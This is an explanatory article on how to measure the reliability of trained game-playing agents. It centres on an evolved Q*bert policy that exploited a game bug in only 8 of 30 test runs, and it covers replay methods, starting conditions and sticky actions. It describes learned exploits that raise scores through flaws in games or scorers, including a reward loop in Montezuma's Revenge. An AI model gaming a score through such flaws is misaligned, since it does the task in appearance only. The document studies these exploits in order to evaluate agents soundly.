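# Reliability of evolved agents: when a learned exploit works in only some test runs, and how to measure it

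## The Q*bert exploit and its thirty test runs

Training an agent by trial and error produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, usually a neural network with fixed weights. Researchers test a policy by running it for a while and recording the outcome. A second run may well give a different outcome, even though the weights have not changed. Reliability is how consistently a policy produces the same outcome across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. One good score is weak evidence of reliability, so an evaluator has to decide how many times to run the policy, from which starting points, and which figure to report.

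Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks at the University of Freiburg to play eight games for the Atari 2600 console. One of their policies exploited a previously unknown bug in Q*bert and scored nearly a million points. The previous best score was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary search. But the same policy, with the same weights, missed the bug in 22 of 30 test runs.

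### How the search produced the policy

A training run is one complete training from a fresh random start, and it produces one policy. A test run is one episode (a whole game, with all its lives) that the finished policy plays with fixed weights. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs for each game and thirty test runs for each resulting policy.

The researchers trained the agent with an evolution strategy, a search that perturbs a policy's weights at random, scores the variants and moves the weights toward the best of them. The method dates from the 1970s, and they wanted to know whether a simple version could perform as well as a more elaborate one that OpenAI had published in 2017. The network had about 1.7 million weights. Its input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was one number for each joystick action. The agent always took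 the action with the highest number, so the same four images always led to the same action.

One round of the search went like this:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add small random numbers to the weights of each.
2. Let every copy play one episode and note the score. This is the copy's fitness, the score by which the search ranks policies.
3. Sort the copies by fitness and throw away all but the best 50.
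4. Average the weights of those 50, counting the higher ranks more, and use the average as the network for the next round.

(The odd number 798 comes from the hardware. The researchers had 400 processors and kept one back, and each of the other 399 handled two copies.)

In the average, the copy at rank *i* is weighted in proportion to ln 50.5 − ln *i*, which works out to about 8.2% of the total weight for the top copy, 3.4% for the tenth and 0.02% for the fiftieth. The weight depends only on rank, so a first-place copy that happens to score a million points gets the same weight as one that comes first by a single cube.

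The network that the researchers finally tested was the average from the last round, and no copy that earned a fitness score had exactly those weights. *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack*, an article in Inverse, wrongly describes a search that picks a winner, mutates it and repeats. Each round of that search would start from a network that had already scored well, but in the actual algorithm the new network starts with no score. The researchers did use their spare processor to play two episodes with the current average in each round, but they used those scores for the learning curves and not for the ranking.

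Every episode, in training and in testing, began with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent did nothing (a no-op start). An episode could last at most 25,000 decisions. The agent made a decision every fourth frame, so the limit works out to 100,000 frames, or a little under 28 minutes of play at 60 frames a second.

### The game and the two exploits

In Parker Brothers' 1983 manual for the Atari Q*bert cartridge, the player hops a small creature around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube it lands on. When the whole pyramid has the right colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. A snake named Coily chases the creature, and the official way to get rid of him is to lure him over the edge by escaping on a flying disc. A cube earns 25 points, luring Coily off earns 500, and finishing a round earns 3,100. The pyramid has six rows, according to Arcade History's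 entry on cartridge PB5360, which makes 21 cubes. A first round with points only for the cubes and for finishing is therefore worth 3,625. At that rate, reaching a million points by honest play would take about 275 pyramids.

The Freiburg search found two strategies that avoid this work. Both are exploits, meaning learned strategies that raise the score through a flaw in the game, the simulator or the scorer.

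In the first, the agent collects some points and then stops working on the pyramid. It waits until the enemy is right beside it and jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies, the agent collects the points, and the cycle starts over. The version of *Back to Basics* published at the IJCAI-18 conference attributes the trick to a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had first explained that the points from the kill were enough to earn back the lost life, which cannot be right under the printed rules, where extra lives come from finishing rounds. Atari Compendium, a catalogue of oddities in the console's games, credits a player, Tom E. Swingle, with a closely related trick, a jump off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily just behind.

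The second exploit was new. The agent completes the first pyramid, but the game does not move on to the second. Instead, the platforms start to blink, the agent hops about with no visible purpose, and the score rises rapidly. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that this "certainly doesn't look right" and that he would not expect it in the arcade version (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). The conference paper links to a reproduction on an original console, so the exploit was not an artefact of the researchers' emulator.

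The score of nearly a million depends partly on the time limit. The episode ended only because it ran out of frames, and as far as anyone could tell, the agent would have kept scoring. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that when an agent never dies, its score grows more or less in line with the time allowed, and that published evaluations have used limits of both five and thirty minutes. If this exploit scores at a steady rate, it would have earned less than a fifth as much under a five-minute limit (our calculation).

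Researchers still find bugs like this in games they have used for years. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent gets a reward for touching a certain platform while holding a key, and it can go back for another key and repeat this indefinitely. The researchers wrote a detector to keep their algorithm out of this loop.

### What the thirty scores must have looked like

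In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention in a single sentence that 22 of the 30 test runs gave a low score. The notes with their code put it the other way round. In liorfuks's *meta_pop*, a copy of that code, they advise anyone who wants to see the bug to rerun the program until it appears, and add that it appeared in 8 runs of 30. They also link a video of a failed attempt, and label their showcase of all the games "cherry picked", which is more candour than most demonstration videos get. The sentence about the 22 low scores is missing from the conference version. Its readers have only the results table, which gives these figures for the game (mean score over thirty test runs, ± the spread):

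| Search and training time | Best training run | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| Freiburg strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |
| OpenAI's strategy, rebuilt in Freiburg, 5 hours | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

What kind of thirty scores average 263,242 with a spread of 433,050? Suppose that eight runs each scored some high value H and twenty-two each scored some low value L. Then

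mean = (8H + 22L) / 30

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(8 × 22) / 30 ≈ 0.442 × (H − L)

For the standard deviation to be 433,050, H and L must differ by about 979,000. The first equation then gives about 2,100 for L and 981,000 for H. These values assume that the researchers divided by 30 when they calculated the standard deviation. If they divided by 29, the other common convention, the values would be about 6,500 and 969,000. The second training run supports 30. Points in this game come in multiples of 25, and twenty-eight scores of 16,675 plus two of 16,650 give a mean of 16,673.3 and a standard deviation of 6.2 with a divisor of 30, but 6.3 with 29.

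The eight high scores were probably not all equal. Any variation within the two groups would account for some of the published spread, so the gap between the groups would be smaller, with the high average a little lower and the low average higher. A safe reading is that eight runs scored somewhere near 970,000 or 980,000 and the other twenty-two scored a few thousand each.

The table row almost certainly belongs to the policy with 22 failures, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If there were seven equal high runs, each would have to exceed a million, and the supposedly low runs would average over 24,000. If there were nine, the low scores would have to be negative. Eight high runs out of thirty fit the scores, and eight is also the number in the code notes.

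So on this reconstruction, no run scored near the published mean of 263,242. The closest runs were more than 250,000 points below it, and the rest were about 700,000 above. The figure after the ± doesn't help if read as a range around the mean, because the bottom of that range is about −170,000 and the game never takes points away.

In the other rows, each of the three Freiburg policies got the same score in all thirty of its test runs after one hour of training, despite the random no-ops. After five hours, none of them did. OpenAI's strategy produced a policy that scored 12,775 in every run. The exploiting policy's mean is about twenty times as high, but it would probably have scored below 12,775 in most of its thirty runs (arithmetic).

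### The same trouble in other games

Solutions that don't rely on a bug can be unreliable too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that both evolution strategies often find solutions that are not robust to noise, with large differences in score between test runs of the same network. Their example is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The best policy learned to drill a hole at one side and let the ball bounce around behind the wall, as strong players do. It averaged 105.7 points with a spread of 158. The researchers call even this solution "not stable" because from some starts the agent quickly loses with only a few points.

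The paper's Pong results are even starker, though it reports them without comment. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21, and the score is the difference between the two sides, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The best of the three policies won 21 to 0 in all thirty test runs. The second averaged 11.2 ± 17.8, which fits twenty-three wins by 21 to 0 and seven losses by 0 to 21. The third averaged −9.8 ± 18.6, which fits eight such wins and twenty-two such losses. These counts are inferred from the reported averages and spreads, but hardly any other mix of scores gives spreads that large around those means. The third policy's split happens to match the eight and twenty-two in Q*bert, although no bug is involved in Pong. In each run the policy wins either every point or none, and the start of the episode seems to determine which.

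In the conclusion of their IJCAI paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues list high variance as a weakness of both strategies, whether between training runs with identical settings or between test runs of one trained policy. The Q*bert results show both kinds. Three training runs that differed only in their random numbers produced policies with mean scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, and the first of those policies scored well in some of its thirty test runs and poorly in others.

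The researchers could not explain the bug, and wrote that the game fails to advance "for an unknown reason". They also did not work out why the same weights triggered the bug from some starts but not others. The preprint mentions only "different initial environment conditions", though players who later tried the glitch by hand found that much depends on a slight pause before the first jump after the round ends.

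## Finding out why one policy succeeds in some runs and fails in others

All thirty Q*bert test runs used the same weights, so something else must have differed between the eight that triggered the bug and the twenty-two that didn't. To find out what, an evaluator lists everything that can vary from run to run, then replays the runs with only one of those things allowed to vary until one run succeeds and another fails.

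### What can vary

| What can vary | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The number of idle steps before the agent takes over | Load the same saved state each time |
| Randomness in the environment | An enemy that turns left or right by chance | Save and restore the random number generator |
| Sampled actions | A policy that draws its next action from a set of probabilities | Fix the random seed of the draws |
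| Numerical noise | Two processors that round the same sum differently | Use the same machine and software |
| The scorer | A counter that wraps round to zero | Score the recorded run again |

Agents built on language models usually sample their actions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents on business software, traces large differences in score to small differences in sampling at a few decision points. Turning sampling off doesn't always make results consistent. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 programming tasks passed in one run and failed in the other, even though both runs used temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choices.

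Numerical noise can change a finished policy's choice of action only where its two top-rated actions are almost tied. It matters more in training, where the errors accumulate. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a group of training runs that started from identical networks and used identical random choices in a deterministic environment. The graphics processor was the only thing left uncontrolled, and its small errors compounded into different results.

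The software can also change between tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a number that could not be reproduced because a software dependency had changed, though the problem looked like the effect of an unlucky random seed. It recommends checking the library versions and the scoring script before blaming chance.

### Checking the score first

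The scorer is a good place to start, because checking it takes little work and a faulty scorer can make a steady policy look erratic. Toromanoff and colleagues found this problem in the Atari game Asterix. Their agent's scores climbed to a million and then fell to seemingly random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. Whenever the score reached a million, the emulator sent a reward of minus one million, and the total went back to zero.

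If a game's score counter resets to zero at 1,000,000, a strong agent that earns 1,050,000 points in one run and 1,900,000 in the next would have recorded scores of 50,000 and 900,000. A weaker agent that earned 950,000 every time would look both better and steadier.

Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and they see signs of it in Asterix scores that two other groups published. None of the 61 games they tested has a genuine penalty of more than 1,000 points, so they advise evaluators to watch for very large negative rewards and ignore them.

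The low scores in Q*bert were almost certainly real failures rather than high scores that had rolled over. The game's on-screen counter does wrap at 100,000, but wrapped scores would be scattered over the whole range, and the twenty-two low scores seem to have averaged only a few thousand.

### Replaying the runs

After confirming the score, the evaluator takes a successful run and a failed run and records, at each step, the game state, the image the network receives, its output for each action, and the action it takes. Both runs also have to be replayable, which takes more care than one might expect.

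Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested replay in an environment whose software tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model so that only the environment could vary. They saved 24 intermediate states and restored each one five times, in processes that all started from the same random seed. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

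The snapshots had left out only the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault, and neither would checking the final grade, which was the same in every case.

According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the Freiburg policy's network normalises its internal signals using 128 game screens, which the program collected by playing at random before training began. A replay with the right weights but a new set of screens would therefore run a slightly different policy.

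The evaluator then compares the two faithful replays, looking for the first step at which they differ. Software engineers do something similar with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail. *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting* describes RootFinder, a tool that searches the logs of passing and failing runs for differences.

### Finding the difference that matters

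The first difference between two runs may not affect the outcome. Two games of Q*bert that start a few frames apart differ from the first frame, even if only in the game's internal clocks. To find out whether a difference matters, the evaluator has to restart the run from just before and just after it and compare how often the agent succeeds.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, turned this idea into a measurement. They took failed attempts by a language-model agent to fix bugs in real software, rebuilt the state that the agent had reached after a given step, and let it carry on from there many times with fresh random choices. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

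V(t) = the probability of success if the agent carries on from step t

and the loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). At the start of a failed run, V equals the agent's success rate on the task. At the end it is zero. The losses along the way therefore add up to the success rate, and the step with the largest loss is the decisive one.

Testing every step would be expensive, so the researchers searched for the drop:

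1. Run eight continuations from every fifth step, and from every tenth step after the fiftieth.
2. Find neighbouring test points between which the success rate differs by at least 0.25.
3. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the drop, and repeat until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
4. Run more continuations on both sides of the largest drop, up to 32 each, to make sure that it is real.

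Even so, each failed run took 331 continuations on average. The method also depends on exact replay, and the researchers could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried. The other 24 printed values that changed between replays.

Reading the record takes much less effort than testing steps directly, but it is a poor substitute. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read the failed runs and name the first mistake. The models gave 162 answers for 47 runs, and only 7 named the decisive step. The researchers tested 95 of the named steps directly, and at 64 of them the chance of success did not fall. A human annotator wasn't clearly better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested steps. In many runs, no single step caused the failure, because the drop in the chance of success was spread over several steps and none of them accounted for half of it.

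An evaluator can't restore a physical robot to an exact state, but can still divide each episode into stages and count the failures in each stage. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares policies for a low-cost robot arm that has to reach a ball. Four versions of a policy called SmolVLA, trained with different random seeds, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten episodes. Most of the difference came from episodes in which the arm never started moving, which numbered 8, 7, 4 and 0 respectively. When the arm did move, it succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 episodes, and chance alone could easily produce differences of that size.

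Two versions of another type of policy on the same arm differed at a later stage. Both moved in every episode and nearly always missed on the first grasp, but one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the other did so in only 2 of 20. These counts compare separately trained policies, but counting outcomes at each stage also works for repeated runs of one policy. The counts also show which stage needs fixing, since more practice at grasping won't help an arm that never starts moving.

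### What differed in Q*bert

The Freiburg agent always took its top-rated action, so random sampling of actions can't explain why its runs differed. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the Atari environment as fully deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same state always lead to the same result. Numerical noise is hard to exclude completely, but several other Q*bert policies from the Freiburg study got exactly the same score in all thirty of their runs, which would be surprising if noise had much effect. The remaining explanation is that the runs started differently, which is the only difference the researchers mention.

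If only the number of idle steps varies, two runs with the same number are identical, so there are at most 31 different episodes, from zero idle steps to thirty. Anyone with the saved network could play all 31 and record which ones lead to the bug, though nobody seems to have published such a list.

A few idle frames before the agent's first hop can change the rest of the game. Thirty frames last half a second, or two seconds if the agent holds each idle step for four frames, as it does its other actions. The game's timers and animations advance during that time, so the enemies may be a little further along in their cycles than in another run. The agent also receives only every fourth frame, so a shift of one, two or three frames changes which moments it sees. When the network rates two actions almost equally, a slightly different picture can change which one it chooses. Q*bert then hops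 another way, Coily follows him along another route, and by the end of the pyramid the two games may have little in common.

Idle frames do not always change the score. The policies that scored the same in every run either played the same way from every start or changed their play without losing points. Hopping from cube to cube to change the colours tolerates much more variation in play than an exploit that depends on where the enemy is at the moment the round ends.

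The method of Shen and colleagues needs an adjustment here. Before the emulator draws the number of idle steps, the chance of triggering the bug is about 8/30, or 0.27. After the draw, it is either 0 or 1 for the rest of the game, because nothing else is random. The whole loss therefore occurs at step zero, so the curve doesn't show what goes wrong on the pyramid.

To get a useful curve, an evaluator would have to add a small disturbance at each saved step and count how often the bug still appears. The disturbance could be a few extra idle frames or sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. If the bug still appeared after disturbances early in the round but not after those near its end, that would mean the bug depends on the timing at the end. No one seems to have run this experiment on the Freiburg policy, and the best evidence comes from people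 who tried to trigger the bug by hand.

### What players found out about the bug

LS650 (2018) opened a thread about the news on AtariAge, a forum for players of old Atari consoles, at the end of February 2018. The user Atariboy suspected a faulty emulator. Another user, Mr SQL, had once seen the blinking pyramid on a real console without knowing what caused it.

In a second thread, opened by mckafka99 (2018), a user called FujiSkunk gives a fuller account of the bug, having seen it often but never been able to trigger it consistently. FujiSkunk linked it to moving the joystick while the game was still awarding the end-of-round bonus, and was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the board. These are memories of games played long before and may be inaccurate, but they suggest that the bug was about as unreliable for a person as it was for the network.

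By early April 2018, a user called gsampson35 had reported reproducing the bug on a console and posted a video. The method was to copy the agent's moves, pause for a split second when the round ends, and then move, which let Q*bert hop around on the bottom two rows.

Atari Compendium comes closest to a controlled comparison. If a player repeats the agent's exact sequence of moves, on a real cartridge or in the emulator Stella, a red Coily appears after a while and the next round begins normally. If the player makes the same moves but pauses slightly before the first jump after completing the round, the glitch continues. The site doesn't give the number of attempts, so the comparison demonstrates the effect of timing but doesn't measure how often the glitch continues.

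A possible mechanism came in July 2020, when a user called ChildOfCv revived LS650's thread. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, according to *Atari 2600 Specifications*, and unrelated values sit side by side in it. ChildOfCv proposed the following chain of events:

1. A counter controls Coily's movement. When it reaches 7, the program chooses his next square, and when it reaches 0, he moves there.
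2. At the end of a round, the program sets the counter to 32, which freezes Coily for a moment. If the program has already chosen a square for him, the counter now runs down through 7 a second time, and the program chooses again. Coily ends up moving two squares at once.
3. In the agent's game, the round ended with Q*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. A double move would carry Coily to a seventh row, and the pyramid has only six.
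4. The program keeps a list of horizontal positions, one for each row that an object can occupy. The entry for a seventh row would fall just past the end of the list, on the memory location where the game keeps its countdown for the end-of-round bonus (address $D0).
5. Coily's position keeps overwriting the countdown, which never reaches zero, and the round never ends.

This would explain why Coily vanishes from the screen and why the game never moves on. It also fits FujiSkunk's memory that Coily had to be on the board. The outcome would depend on timing, since the double move can only happen if the round ends after the program has chosen Coily's next square and before he gets there. A few idle frames at the start could shift the end of the round into or out of that interval.

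The post doesn't mention the pause before the first jump. The pause could be connected to what the post describes, because the program's second choice depends on where Q*bert is at that moment, and an early jump might draw Coily somewhere harmless. But this connection is a guess that rests on another guess.

ChildOfCv called the idea "just a theory", had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that shows memory contents, and asked other users for a saved state. No later confirmation seems to have been published. The theory would be easy to test by running one successful and one failed game in an emulator and comparing two values at the end of the round. In the successful game, Coily's row should be 7, and memory location $D0 should hold his horizontal position instead of the countdown. In the failed game, neither should be true. Until someone runs this test, the reproduction on a console is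 reasonably well supported, the pause is plausible, and the overwritten countdown is a good hypothesis.

### How small disturbances grow

A learned policy can be very sensitive to its starting point even when there is no bug to hit or miss. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, in a fully deterministic simulator. They used the Lyapunov exponent, which gives the rate at which two almost identical runs move apart:

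λ = (1/t) × ln(distance after t steps / distance at the start)

in the limit of a very small starting distance and a very long run. If λ is negative, the two runs converge and the disturbance dies out. If it is positive, the distance grows exponentially until it is as large as the system allows. Long-term prediction is then impossible for anyone who knows the starting state only approximately.

The researchers trained policies with three common algorithms on seven tasks, with three policies for each combination of algorithm and task. They started each policy from 20 different states, shifted each state by 0.0001 units, and tracked the difference between the shifted and unshifted runs for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small. For comparison, they also measured a controller that did nothing.

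With the do-nothing controller, the exponent was zero in every task. Two of the three algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced policies with negative exponents on the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the four tasks with more complicated bodies, all three produced policies with positive exponents. Since the bodies alone didn't amplify the disturbance, the amplification must come from the loop between policy and body, in which a change in position changes the action, which then changes the next position.

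For the third algorithm, Dreamer V3, the average exponent on the walking task was 0.161 per step. That works out to a small difference growing tenfold about every 14 steps and ten-thousandfold in 57. In an example with one SAC policy, the researchers tilted the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start and changed nothing else. After about 50 steps the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards differed widely.

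Runs can also diverge without hurting the score. Dreamer V3's pole-balancing policies had a positive exponent of 0.025 but earned an average reward of 979 out of 1,000. The pole wobbled differently in each run but stayed up. On the walking tasks, the rewards diverged too. An evaluator therefore can't stop at the first difference between a good run and a bad one, because that difference may not have affected the score.

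Training can partly reduce this sensitivity. Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3 that discourages policies whose predicted futures spread apart. On a standing task, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while the average reward fell only from 973 to 962. Results on other tasks were mixed. The reward on a running task fell from 738 to 675, and the exponent remained positive on six of the seven tasks.

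These exponents don't carry over directly to Atari games, where the joystick has only a few positions and timing can't shift by less than one frame. But each action still affects the game's state, which in turn affects the next action, and scores from fixed Atari policies vary a great deal. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten networks for each combination of three algorithms and five games, then had each network play its game 100 times.

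In Q*bert, the scores of networks trained with the a2c algorithm fell into two clusters, with few in between, both for individual networks and for all ten together. Networks trained with acktr or ppo2 did not show the two clusters on the same game, and Clary and colleagues conclude that the game alone is probably not responsible. But they did not hold the possible sources of randomness fixed one at a time, so we can't tell from their scores why one game falls in the upper cluster and the next in the lower.

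## Choosing the conditions under which to test

A policy has no success rate on its own. Whether the Freiburg agent triggered the Q*bert bug seems to have depended on how the game started, so its share of successes also depends on which starts the evaluator uses and how often each comes up. If c is one set of conditions, such as a particular number of idle frames, then

success rate = Σ p(c) × s(c)

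where p(c) is the probability that a test run takes place under c, and s(c) is the chance that the policy succeeds under c.

The evaluator chooses p(c), and the choice can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose the game is deterministic and a policy triggers a bug after one to eight idle frames but never after more. An evaluator who picks the number of idle frames at random between 1 and 30 will find a success rate of about 27%. One who picks between 1 and 10 will find 80%, and one who always waits 20 frames will find zero. Each rate is correct for its own test conditions, so an evaluator has to choose the conditions before seeing any results and state them next to the rate.

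### Five ways to vary an Atari game

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain how programmers got round this in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*. Many games advanced a pseudo-random number generator once per frame, starting at the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to begin playing, so each game started from a different point in the sequence. A computer program that always begins on the same frame gets the same game each time.

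Researchers therefore add variation of their own. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, compare the main methods. (The Arcade Learning Environment is the software through which most researchers connect agents to Atari games.)

| Method | What happens | What it catches | What it misses or spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op start | The agent does nothing for a random number of steps | A policy that works from only one start | The rest of the game is still deterministic |
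| Human start | The game begins at a random point from a person's game | A policy that can't cope with unfamiliar positions | The rest is still deterministic, and scores from different starts aren't comparable |
| Random action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the agent's choice | Memorised sequences of actions | One random move can kill an agent that is playing well |
| Random frame skip | Each action lasts a random number of frames | Sequences that need exact timing | New actions still take effect instantly, and the agent can't react until the current one ends |
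| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes repeats in place of the new one | Memorised sequences and exact timing | A policy that always presses the same button |

No-op starts interfere least with the agent, which keeps full control once it begins to play. They make no difference in Freeway, but they matter in most games, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), because a timer controls where the hazards are and a fixed sequence of moves stops working once the timer has advanced. Machado and colleagues warn that algorithms which memorise sequences still do well with no-op starts. Both claims can be true, since an algorithm can memorise a separate sequence for each start.

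Human starts test the agent in more varied situations, but someone has to choose the starting points, and that choice affects the scores. For example, an agent that takes over a game of Pong halfway through can't reach 21 points even if it wins every remaining rally.

### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions. At each frame *t*, the agent asks for an action a(t), and the environment carries out

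A(t) = a(t) with probability 1 − ς

A(t) = A(t − 1) with probability ς

where ς is the stickiness, usually 0.25. A new action therefore starts exactly k frames late with probability ς^k × (1 − ς), provided that the agent keeps asking for it. (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, which would make most actions late.) At a stickiness of 0.25, the action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19%, and two or more frames late in 6%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. An agent that makes a decision every four frames loses a whole decision only about once in 256 times (arithmetic).

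Sticky actions differ from a random delay because the agent can change its action while the old one is still repeating. Machado and colleagues use Q*bert to show why this matters. If the agent is hopping towards the edge of the pyramid, it can let go of the joystick before it lands on the last cube, and the old action will probably have stopped by then. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay ends and may carry Q*bert off the edge.

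### Memorising agents under noise

Machado and colleagues tested whether sticky actions expose memorisation using an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had developed to exploit determinism. It keeps a tree of everything it has tried, with a node for each complete history of actions and screens. In a deterministic game, trying an action once after a given history reveals exactly what will follow. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally takes a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

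The researchers compared the Brute with two algorithms that learn to respond to the screen. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much future score each action will bring. Sarsa(λ) makes similar estimates with a simpler formula and hand-designed descriptions of the image. Each algorithm played 50 million frames of each game, first without sticky actions and then with a stickiness of 0.25. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes:

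| Game | Brute, without → with | Sarsa(λ), without → with | DQN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute's score fell from nearly twice DQN's to a tenth of it. The Brute kept only 4% of its points, while DQN kept 89% (calculated from the scores). An evaluator who tested only the deterministic game would have picked the Brute as the best of the three in both Asterix and Space Invaders.

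These scores come from algorithms that were still learning, and in the second condition they learned with sticky actions switched on. The experiment therefore didn't measure how a finished policy performs when sticky actions are first introduced during testing, as they would be in an evaluation of the Freiburg policy.

Hausknecht and Stone's experiment comes closer to that situation. They took two agents that earlier work had produced with an evolutionary algorithm. The memorising agent had evolved on fully deterministic games. The randomised agent had evolved on the same games with a random action 0.5% of the time, and it scored lower in deterministic play but tolerated noise better. They ran both agents on 61 games to look for a kind of noise that would harm the memorising agent but not the randomised one.

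They began with no-op starts of 0 to 499 steps. The memorising agent's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero anyway. But the randomised agent's scores also fell a lot, and the researchers concluded that the method may be too harsh. Random actions drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores even at a rate of 0.5%. Randomly repeating the agent's last action, which is close to sticky actions, reduced the memorising agent's scores just as much but had very little effect on the randomised agent's.

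The Freiburg policy's training fell somewhere between these two. The search varied the start of each episode but added no noise after that, so the policy was never trained with delayed actions.

### Varied starts and exploits that need exact timing

Machado and colleagues give another reason not to rely on varied starts alone. The agent still chooses the exact frame for every action, so it can exploit a bug that needs a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Their example is Q*bert, based on a personal communication from Ziyu Wang. They wrote this in 2017, the year before the Freiburg result, and don't describe the bug, so it may or may not be the same one.

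*First return, then explore* (2020) notes more generally that, even with no-op starts, an agent can still learn strategies that depend on hitting the right frame, which no human player could repeat reliably. It therefore tests its agents with both no-op starts and sticky actions, as *Go-Explore* had done.

The thirty Freiburg runs fit this warning. No-op starts didn't prevent the exploit, though they did expose how unreliable it was.

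With sticky actions, small delays would occur throughout the game, so the same start could succeed in one run and fail in the next. It is hard to predict whether the overall success rate would rise or fall. The delays might spoil the timing in games that now reach the bug, but they might also help games that now just miss it, for instance by adding the slight pause that players found helpful.

### How many different games of Q*bert were there?

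Chrabaszcz and colleagues started each episode with "up to 30" no-ops, which may or may not include zero. They cite OpenAI's published code for preparing the game images. The standard wrapper in that code (a layer of software between the agent and the game) chooses from 1 to 30 no-ops, with each number equally likely. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from a later library of training software, has the same rule. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the wrapper unchanged, which is an inference from their citation, there were 30 possible starts rather than 31, and so at most 30 different games. Each no-op in that code lasts a single frame, so all the starts fall within the first half second.

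Thirty random draws are very unlikely to cover all 30 starts. The expected number of different starts is

30 × (1 − (29/30)^30) ≈ 19

so about 11 starts probably never came up, while others came up two or three times. If exactly eight of the thirty starts lead to the bug, the thirty test runs would on average have tried only about five of those eight (arithmetic). The published 8 out of 30 is therefore an estimate, with the sampling error that any estimate has.

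Playing each start once would take the same thirty runs and give the exact rate for this set of starts. The wrapper has a setting that fixes the number of no-ops, so the evaluator can step through the values from 1 to 30. The results would also give clues about the cause. If the exploit worked at every fourth value, for example, the bug would seem to depend on how the agent's four-frame decisions line up with the game's clock.

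In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) tested seven trained agents this way, running them from 30 starts with different numbers of no-ops. They wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games, such as not losing a life. In 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and rule, the agent kept the rule from every start. In most combinations, the agent either kept the rule in all 30 runs or broke it in all 30, so mixed results like the Q*bert policy's were less common.

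The count of 30 starts holds only if nothing else varies between runs. According to Giacobbe and Kroening, the console's initial memory might vary, because the emulator fills it with random values using a seed taken from the computer's clock. The Farama Foundation maintains the Arcade Learning Environment, and its *ALE Release Notes* also list a September 2021 fix to how the software initialised its random numbers, describing the problem as one of the last barriers to full determinism. The Freiburg tests took place more than three years before that fix.

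In the Freiburg results table, nine of the twelve Q*bert entries that include a spread show exactly zero, which suggests that any leftover randomness was slight. The zeros are weaker evidence about the start than about the rest of the game, because a policy unaffected by a few extra idle frames may also be unaffected by different memory contents. An evaluator can check for leftover randomness by playing each start twice and comparing the two runs.

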